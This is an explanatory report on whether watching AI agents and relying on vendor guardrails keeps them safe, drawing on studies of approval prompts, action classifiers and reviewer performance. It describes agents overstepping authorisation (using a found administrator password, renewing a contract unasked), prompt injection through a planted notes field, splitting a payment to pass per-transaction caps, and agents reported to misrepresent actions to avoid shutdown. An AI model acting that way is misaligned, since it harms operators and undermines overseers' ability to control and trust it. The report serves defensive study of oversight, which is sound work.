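# Is watching AI agents and relying on vendor guardrails enough to keep them safe in use?

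## What watching an agent and relying on its vendor's guardrails involve

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running commands, changing database records or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Researchers have not agreed on a definition; this one follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the maker of the Claude models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, adds that agents pursue loosely specified goals and run without continuous human intervention. The user therefore asks for a result, and the agent chooses the steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call the difference between the request and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They treat failures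 in that gap as ordinary events that will become rarer as agents improve but will not disappear.

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and gives it access to systems. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or the agent product. The agent may run on the operator's machines while the vendor hosts only the model, or the vendor may host everything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, states that even when the vendor hosts everything, the operator has to decide which data the agent may reach, what authority it holds and when a person must approve its actions. The operator also remains responsible for the outcome.

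Many operators rely on observation and vendor guardrails to keep their agents safe. Observation means that someone follows the agent's work live or looks at logs and alerts afterwards. Vendor guardrails are the safeguards that come with the product, such as a model trained to be cautious, prompts for a person's permission, and automatic checks on proposed actions.

### One deletion, followed through the safeguards

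In a hypothetical case, a mail-order company gives an agent access to its customer database and to email, and an employee tells it to "remove the duplicate customer records." The agent compares names and addresses, finds 400 matching pairs, and starts deleting the newer record in each. One pair is a father and son who share a name and a house, and deleting the son's record would mistakenly remove his order history and an open refund.

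The first safeguard is built into the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including taking extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. One mistake it describes is an assistant deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". A cautious model might stop at this point and ask what counts as a duplicate. But it will ask only if something in the data raises doubt, and two records with the same name and address raise very little. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the spec. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

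The next safeguard is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. The employee could save the son's record by refusing, but whether she does depends on what the prompt shows her. She cannot tell father from son in a line of database code with a record number, and it may be the two-hundredth such line she has seen that afternoon. Passi and Singh similarly argue that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In its guide, OpenAI asks operators to show reviewers the proposed effect and the affected resource, which here would mean showing both customer records side by side.

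Some products use an action classifier in place of the employee. This second model judges each proposed action and blocks it or lets it run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced one for the company's programming agent, with a fallback to an approval prompt after repeated blocks, and Cursor, the maker of a code editor, has built its own. Anthropic's classifier interprets consent strictly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch delete. The employee in the example did ask for removals, but this record is not a duplicate. A classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, as Anthropic's did at its launch in March 2026, cannot detect that.

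If all three let the deletion through, the log records it. According to OpenAI's guide, a log should include at least who started the task, which agent acted, the action and its target, any approvals, and what actually changed. The log helps only if it is intact and someone can spot trouble in it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an update agent has write access to a whole file system. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. In another of their scenarios, an attacker works through a trusted purchasing agent, and the log entries look legitimate, which delays detection.

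An alert is a rule that notifies somebody when a pattern appears in the log, such as more than 100 deletions in ten minutes. If the son's record was the twelfth to be deleted, the alert comes too late for him, but it may still help others, because a person who reacts quickly can halt the job with some 300 pairs untouched. To halt it fully, the operator has to both end the task and revoke its credentials, two steps that are easily confused. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a valid access token with another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

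Human review comes last, perhaps a week later. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary ("400 duplicates removed") will find nothing wrong. Passi and Singh saw a similar case in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent had to average the movement of a group of fruit flies but used one fly to represent them all. The result happened to fall within tolerance, and the team found the error only when it retraced the steps. Retracing is slow. Passi and Singh also cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. In the mail-order company, the first person to notice may well be the son, when he calls about his refund. The detection delay is the time between the deletion and that call.

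The model's caution, the prompt and the classifier can prevent the deletion, because each comes into play before the command runs. The log, the alert and the review can only report it. A report may be enough if somebody can still repair the damage, as with many deletions. But if the agent emails the list of supposed duplicates to an outside firm for checking, a report one second later does not bring the data back. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and points out that even an approval step, which can stop a reply from being sent, does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or close other routes by which they might leak. Operators choose different kinds of response. The Paypers reported that in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 38% of respondents require human approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24%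 require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically.

### What narrow permissions and a backup would add

An external limit is a restriction enforced by a system outside the agent, so it does not depend on the model's caution or an employee's attention. The company could give the agent a database account that can mark records as duplicates but not delete them, and a mail account that can reach only colleagues. If the agent then mistook the son for a duplicate, it would mislabel his record, and a person could correct the label before anything was deleted. If the account must be able to delete duplicates, the agent could delete the son's record by the same mistake. A cap of 50 deletions per run would limit the damage but would not find the error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents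 only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would rule out giving an agent any access to a customer database.

A backup makes a deletion reversible but does not prevent it. It works only if the agent cannot reach the copy and somebody notices the loss before the backup expires. A company that keeps its backups for thirty days cannot use them to fix a mistake it discovers after six weeks. A backup also cannot undo the email to the outside firm.

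OpenAI's guide has two terms for what such limits change. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place, and the "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential thing an agent can finish before another independent decision. With free write access and no prompt, the maximum completed effect in the example is the loss of the whole customer table. The guide also separates enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews an action and recommends escalation. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. An action classifier falls somewhere between the two, because it does block actions but relies on a model's judgement to decide which ones.

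### Four causes of dangerous actions

The job can go wrong in ways other than mixing up father and son. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user authorised. After dealing with the duplicates, it might delete customers who have ordered nothing for five years, or respond to an access error by using an administrator's password it found in a file. Anthropic considers this behaviour tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. In a commercial example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices sees that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract.

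An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, as with the son's record. Mistaking the live database for a test copy would be worse.

In a prompt injection, somebody tries to redirect the agent by planting text in material it reads. For example, a customer could use the notes field of his own record to tell the agent to email the full customer list to a certain address. The agent would read this instruction while comparing entries.

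The fourth cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, however, say in their guidance that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down.

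The cause matters because the safeguards work better against some of the four than others. A model's own caution offers some protection against haste and misreading, much less once planted text has redirected the model, and no reliable protection if the model's goals are the problem. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two causes for which it had examples from internal testing, and argues that blocking the action is the right defence whichever cause produced it. A database account without permission to delete also gives the same protection against all four causes.

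### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a safeguard tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are harmless. If the safeguard lets through 2 of the dangerous ones, its miss rate is 20%. If it also blocks 9 of the harmless ones, its false-alarm rate is 10%.

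Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. A stricter setting might catch 9 of the 10 wrong deletions but also block 27 of the 90 right ones, and an operator with work to finish may well switch it off. Approving everything gives a false-alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

The reviewer's job is harder when wrong deletions are rare. If the safeguard keeps its original 20% miss rate and 10% false-alarm rate, but the agent proposes 1,000 deletions with the same 10 wrong ones among them, the safeguard still catches 8 but also blocks 99 harmless deletions. Only about one stop in thirteen is then a real problem, and a person who handles those stops will learn to expect false alarms. The miss rate also doesn't measure severity, since losing a dormant account and losing an open refund each count as one miss.

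### Three yardsticks of "adequate"

Whether a 20% miss rate is adequate depends on the standard. One standard is whether the arrangement is safer than what operators would otherwise do. Anthropic applies this standard openly, calling its classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks and arguably a regression for those who approve every action with care. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses an average user clicking through prompts as its benchmark. This benchmark fairly describes the likely alternative, but it is easy to beat if the average user barely reads the prompts.

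The second yardstick is whether the remaining harm is low enough for the stakes. Two wrong deletions from a hospital's only copy of its patient records are much more serious than two from a newsletter list with a nightly backup. On the ten-point severity scale in the same Anthropic post, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. An arrangement can easily meet the first yardstick and fail this one. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

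The third is compliance with the operator's duties under law, contracts or a regulator's expectations. If a rule requires a person to decide, it may matter little that the classifier outperforms a tired employee. In their non-binding guidance, the agencies ask for human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes "deletion of critical records" as one of their examples.

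Vendors are the main defenders of the practice. Anthropic defends it most explicitly, arguing that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Passi and Singh, the six agencies, and security firms such as Cequence dispute this. Cequence sells protection for agents and commissioned a survey titled *Agents Without Guardrails*, TechInformed reported. OpenAI is also a vendor, but its guide calls instructions alone a weak defence and recommends backing them with independent controls.

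## When supervision can stop harm in time: the arguments

The first argument for relying on observation and vendor guardrails is that most agent actions are minor. An agent spends much of its time reading files, running tests and editing drafts, and a person can reverse nearly all of this work. Anthropic estimated from its own traffic that fewer than 1% of agent actions were irreversible. A supervisor who approves every step therefore spends almost all her time on steps that don't need her attention. She loses little by letting those steps run if she can intervene in the few that matter.

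Defenders also argue that the vendor is better placed than the operator to build the safeguard. The mail-order company may see one wrongful deletion a year, while a vendor with thousands of customers sees the same mistake in many forms and can protect every customer with one correction to its classifier. Operators' own rules are often loose, because someone tired of approval prompts can write a rule that lets the agent run any script, which removes almost all restraint.

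On this view, even late observation is useful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people review many runs over days or weeks and change the system to prevent future harm. A log that reaches the vendor too late to protect one customer can still help protect the next, but only if the mistake is one that recurs and the log reaches somebody who can change the product.

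### Whether the supervisor is ready to step in

All of this assumes that the supervisor will still be able to intervene when needed. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes her less able to do so. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and the supervisor is usually the user, who also wants the job finished. She starts approving prompts without looking closely. Over time she also loses practice at the task, and with it the ability to recognise a bad step. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

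Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If vendors treat approvals as evidence of success when they train agents, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries that are even harder to scrutinise.

If they are right, the defenders' strongest point, that dangerous actions are rare, is also part of why supervisors become less alert. The support for the argument is uneven. The worry about attention rests on decades of research into automation, whereas much of the evidence for fading skill comes from developers' own accounts and from studies of people using chatbots or decision aids, including an early brain-activity study of essay writers. The feedback loop is still a conjecture.

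One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent's supervisor has to authorise actions while a plan is still running. They also think agents are changing too fast for good habits to form. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would fix the problem, because using them takes attention, which the supervisor is short of. Their own remedies keep human supervisors, who would review finished batches of related changes instead of single steps, rotate between tasks, and have their attention tested with deliberately planted errors. The dispute is therefore partly about staff time, which this kind of supervision requires and the operator probably hoped to save.

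Vendors can rightly answer that an action classifier does not get tired, but some classifiers refer doubtful cases to a person, and the outcome then depends on human attention again.

### Whether anyone can afford to watch

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that the real-time monitoring that regulators and developers increasingly rely on is not yet mature enough for the number of agents companies are deploying. Their example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Keeping a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and even if the bank were willing to pay, the records would be scattered among companies that do not share them. Software that checks the activity as it happens adds computing costs, and when it flags a case, someone who understands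 lending must decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client.

The computing overhead looks like the easiest of these burdens to reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves report that Anthropic cut the overhead of its constitutional classifiers, which screen model outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flagged. A similar saving in the lending expert's time is harder to see. Srikumar and Nguyen advise monitoring heavily where the stakes are high and lightly elsewhere, so that an agent summarising meetings gets less scrutiny than one checking loan applications. Most defenders of monitoring could accept that. Srikumar and Nguyen also defend monitoring against people who would rely on limits alone, because a limit stops only the failures that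 somebody predicted.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Sometimes steps that are each allowed add up to harm, so there is no single bad step to catch. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article from a research and advisory firm, describes a hypothetical company that caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent with a request to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, and each passes the check. In another example, an agent looks up 200 customer records one by one, as its permissions allow, and compiles them into a database that no individual user may export. In a third, five agents each obey a limit of one message per customer per day, so the customer gets five messages.

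A person approving the transfers one at a time could make the same mistake as the automatic check, particularly if the transfers were an hour apart. A reviewer who reads the whole log is more likely to spot the problem, because the log shows the sequence of transfers, but by then the money has gone.

An operator can also write limits that take earlier actions into account. One kind of product Forrester describes ties the payment to the invoice and accepts only one payment process against it, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the sum. However, someone has to anticipate the need for that rule. Other products compare the agent's plan with company policy before it starts, which works only if the agent keeps to the plan, and an agent bought from another company may not reveal its plan at all. Others watch for drift during the run and halt it. The examples of harm are thought experiments,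 so they don't show how often such harm occurs, but an ordinary agent could split a payment into five transfers.

### The race between detection and harm

A supervisor who notices the trouble still has to be quick enough. Observation prevents harm only if

**detection delay + time to stop < time to harm**

The time to stop runs from detection until somebody has halted the agent and, where necessary, reversed what it did. The time to harm runs from the action until its effect is beyond repair. With some illustrative times, the condition gives different answers for different actions, and even for the same action under different arrangements:

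| Action | Time to harm | Person who checks the log every hour | Monitor that stops the action within five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing the customer list to an outside firm | Under a second | Too late | Too late |
| The same email, with a ten-minute hold in the outbox | Ten minutes | Usually too late | In time |
| Deleting customer records, with a backup that lasts 30 days | 30 days | In time, if she recognises the mistake | In time, if it recognises the mistake |

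No amount of diligence helps with the first row. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt automated systems, gives the similar example of an agent that sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Reversing the trades is slow, costly and never complete.

Stopping harm can take a long time even when software does it. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents during an agent's run and repairs the damage. Detecting an incident took only a small fraction of the run, but containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats halting an agent as only part of the job. It assigns responsibility for reversing the agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may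 be the operator, the platform provider or both.

Detection can also come before the harm. Perez cites a monitor that Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori built for agents that drift out of bounds through steps that each look reasonable. It caught 94.7% of violations, with an average of 3.7 steps of warning. If each step takes two seconds, that is a little over seven seconds, which is ample for an automatic stop but of little use to a person whose attention is elsewhere.

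All three times vary from one incident to the next, so a safeguard will act in time in some incidents and too late in others. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates how likely an agent is to reach a catastrophe within a fixed window. In its simulation of a warehouse robot with a window of 0.75 seconds, controls cut that probability by a factor of about 1.5, to 51%. The simulation used default parameters, not measurements from a real robot, so the result only illustrates how controls can reduce the risk and still fail to prevent a catastrophe about half the time.

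Defenders have a good reply to the timing objection: an operator can delay the harm instead of speeding up the supervisor. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes code while secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Shutting the agent down achieves little if its code has already reached a product. The paper proposes holding all the agent's code until it passes review, so that a slow reviewer delays the release but does not let the harm through. If someone detects the problem after the release, the developers trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state and remove it for another check.

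The ten-minute hold on the email works the same way. But a hold is more than observation, because it prevents the action from taking effect. It also removes some of the speed the operator wanted from an agent.

### What the missed actions cost

No safeguard catches everything, so an operator also needs to know what the misses will cost. Over many actions,

**expected loss = number of actions × share that is dangerous × share missed by every layer × mean loss from a missed action**

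Suppose an operator's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A single classifier screens them with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rates Anthropic published for its own classifier. Of the 10 dangerous actions a day, it stops about 8.3 and lets 1.7 through. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one in six blocked actions is dangerous.

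Whether 1.7 misses a day is tolerable depends almost entirely on how much harm each miss does. If the average miss costs $10 to fix, the expected loss is $17 a day, which is too little to justify hiring anyone to reduce it. At $10,000 a miss, the expected loss is $17,000 a day, or about $6.2 million a year.

With ten times as many agents doing the same work, the operator can expect 17 misses and 400 false alarms a day. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each false alarm, the original 40 take 80 minutes and 400 take more than 13 hours, so the operator needs a second reviewer. A small firm whose agent takes 100 actions a day would have a miss only about once every two months, so after a month without one it could easily conclude that the guardrail catches everything.

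Better agents would lower the share of dangerous actions, but an operator who trusts its agents more may also give them more to do. If the share halves while the number of actions triples, the expected loss rises by half.

The mean loss can obscure rare, large losses. If 999 of every 1,000 missed actions cost nothing and the other costs $1 million, the mean loss is $1,000 per missed action and the expected loss is $1,700 a day. But the operator would lose nothing for more than a year and a half, on average, and then lose $1 million at once. That might put a small firm out of business, though a large bank could absorb it.

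Observation doesn't block any actions, but it can reduce the last factor in the formula, the mean loss per missed action. Suppose a missed action costs $20 if someone catches it in time and $1,000 otherwise. If observation catches nine misses in ten in time, the mean loss falls from $1,000 to $118, and the expected loss falls from $1,700 to about $200 a day. If it catches only one in ten in time, the mean loss is still $902.

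The formula leaves out harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Forrester's five transfers would count as five harmless actions with an expected loss of zero. To include this harm, an operator would have to count whole tasks instead of single actions.

### Why a second layer may add little

An operator can add another safeguard to reduce the share of dangerous actions that get past every layer. If a second classifier also has a miss rate of 17% and the two fail independently, 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%, of dangerous actions get past both. The operator in the illustration would then have about two misses a week instead of 1.7 a day. Independence here means that the second classifier is no more likely to miss the actions the first one missed than dangerous actions in general. If both classifiers missed exactly the same actions, adding the second would not reduce the number of misses.

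The difference grows quickly with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a 1% chance of failure falls to one in ten billion if several safety techniques would all have to fail and their failures are independent. Karim and colleagues calculate risk by dividing the threat by the effectiveness of the controls, but they warn operators not to simply multiply the benefits of controls that overlap.

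Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two language models acted as judges, and each missed 10.5%. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The second judge therefore missed about half of what the first had missed. Combining a judge with a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

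To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same result:

**equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all layers) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates)**

The two judges together are equivalent to 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge are equivalent to 2.1. If the two classifiers in the illustration overlapped as much as the two judges, they would let through about one dangerous action a day. The second classifier would still help, but much less than the multiplication suggests.

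Both judges in the pair were Anthropic models, but Yang found no clear advantage in combining judges from different vendors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar finding about code, from a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them achieved less than half of the possible gain. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the share cannot be determined from the data.

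An agent and a guardrail from the same vendor may have even more in common, such as a base model, training data and assumptions about what a user would consent to. If nothing in their training suggests that a father and son might share a name and an address, the agent will propose the deletion and the guardrail will probably allow it. The guardrail also sees only the actions that the agent has not already rejected, which are likely to be the ones that look most reasonable. It may therefore miss a larger share of the harmful ones than it would in a test on a more mixed set.

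A vendor can reduce the overlap by giving the guardrail different information. Anthropic's classifier did not see what the agent read, so it would have missed the father-and-son mistake, but text planted in a file could not influence it directly.

Yang's results do not show how large the overlap between an agent and its guardrail is, since the study compared safeguards only with one another. Nobody in the study tried to craft actions that would evade the safeguards. The rules also had an advantage on most of the test cases because their developers had tuned or patched them on that material. On 87 dangerous actions from less familiar areas, such as cloud identity and software pipelines, the rules missed 53%, and a layer that misses that many is a poor safeguard even if it fails independently of its partner.

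The miss rates also depend on the human supervisor. One judge in the study, which Yang lists as GPT-5.5, often asked for human review instead of allowing or blocking an action. That judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if every such request counts as a catch, and 9.8% if none does. An operator's miss rate between those two figures depends on what the reviewer does with the requests.

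## Experiments on people who supervise agents

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how well people judge the approval prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and they worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

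Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's action classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier performed equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people answering so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that description, but it compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

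### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the tester had approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

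If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89% the classifier stopped alone. Adding a person like these testers to the classifier would stop 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, while adding the classifier to such a person would stop 800 of the 910 the testers missed.

If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, about 100 commands would have passed both (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053), whereas 110 did. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which were the ones the operator most needed them to catch. If every session counts as a separate trial, a gap this wide would arise by chance about once in 200 times. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

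Yang's formula gives 1.9 equivalent layers here, close to the 2 expected if the layers were fully independent. But a supervisor who misses 86% of dangerous commands still adds little protection.

Anthropic makes the classifier and published the result to support turning it on by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had little to lose in a borrowed environment, and might have approved destructive commands that they would refuse on their own computers. But they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made some of them more careful, and anyone who read the prompt could see the danger. The study tested only commands in a programming session. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the study, so a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score.

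The result is good evidence that the classifier beats a typical person clicking through prompts, but much weaker evidence that it beats someone who reads each prompt. It also doesn't show how people would behave if the classifier handled most commands and they saw only the rest.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

Human review can fail because people approve actions without reading the prompt, or because the prompt doesn't show them what is wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also authorises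 any code inside the file.

Better approval prompts seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this step has no reason to refuse.

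Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

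Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging the facts around the consequence appeared to help further, but 20 people per prompt were too few to rule out no effect. Rearranging made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the rearranged version. Harm that builds up over permitted steps is therefore still difficult for people to catch, even when they have the relevant facts.

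The better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times, 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the consequence display. An operator who improves the prompts without reducing their number may tire reviewers sooner.

With the plainest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the forbidden requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, even though the dangers were often harder to see. The two studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison. In particular, half of the requests the volunteers saw were bad and judging them was their only task, whereas Anthropic's testers had code to finish and saw one bad request among many good ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk where violations are rare, so the 24.2% is probably optimistic for an office where almost every request is fine.

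An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) casts some doubt on letting a model handle the harmless actions and send only suspicious ones to a person, which is an obvious remedy if rarity is the problem. In the experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task and seven were overeager, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages when the user had asked for neither.

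One group had to approve or refuse every action. They allowed 94% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overeager ones, so they did distinguish between the two. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and asked about the other ten, which included all seven overeager ones. This group saw fewer prompts, and most of them deserved a refusal, but they were no stricter and approved 46.1% of the overeager actions.

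The approval rate also depended heavily on the action. In the group asked to review every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People seem to have judged whether an action looked useful or intrusive, rather than whether they had asked for it.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 66.8% of the overeager actions they were asked about. The share of overeager actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to approve every action. Yan recruited some of the third group later than the other participants, but the result was similar without those people.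 It is less clear why the third group approved so much, because they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask".

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A person who approves $12 of travel insurance may have decided on the spot that she wants it, and no real money was involved. A stricter measure counts only approvals of actions that the participant had said, before the simulated day, the assistant should never take. In the third group, 56 prompts concerned overeager actions of this kind, and participants approved 24 of them. Participants' sense of control did not indicate how well they supervised the assistant, since Yan found high ratings of control in all three groups.

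### Reviewing finished work

An operator can also let the agent work undisturbed and have someone check the result before using it. The reviewer then sees the whole result and can take her time. The agent may already have run dangerous commands, but the reviewer can still stop a defective result from being used.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this kind of review with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. Participants had to get a passing result before handing over the code, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and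 question the agent.

They noticed the visible failures readily. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they found and fixed 28, or 39%. Success varied widely by task:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Back-to-back classes also merged | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | A member of two classes listed in only one | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
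| Report the status of machines | First reading kept instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | First request in the file kept instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | "HIIT" and "hiit" treated as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total up members' bills | Refunds ignored instead of subtracted | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence stayed near 4 out of 5 whether one or nine of the twelve fixed the defect. Among the missed defects with a confidence rating, 79% received a 4 or 5. An operator would have learned almost nothing about which code was safe by asking these reviewers how sure they were.

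In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those 65 they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Such tests can miss a defect. In the billing task, for example, entering two ordinary charges gives the correct total despite the defect, and entering a cancelled charge doesn't expose it either. The reviewer has to enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance isn't zero. Tests that can't detect the defect still leave reviewers feeling that they have tested the code, which probably explains much of their misplaced confidence.

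In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They misread it in five and recognised the problem in 30, of which they fixed 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. Most failures therefore happened before the reviewer had any such evidence to interpret, so explaining test results better would have prevented only a few failures.

Time on task and self-rated thoroughness were more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, partly because fixing a defect takes time. They also rated themselves as more thorough when they caught one. That rating was useful only for comparing the same person across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not necessarily check more than others.

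Practice or feedback may help. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but chose more relevant tests and interpreted the results better. But they had also learned that the study contained traps, and an employee reviewing ordinary work wouldn't have that warning.

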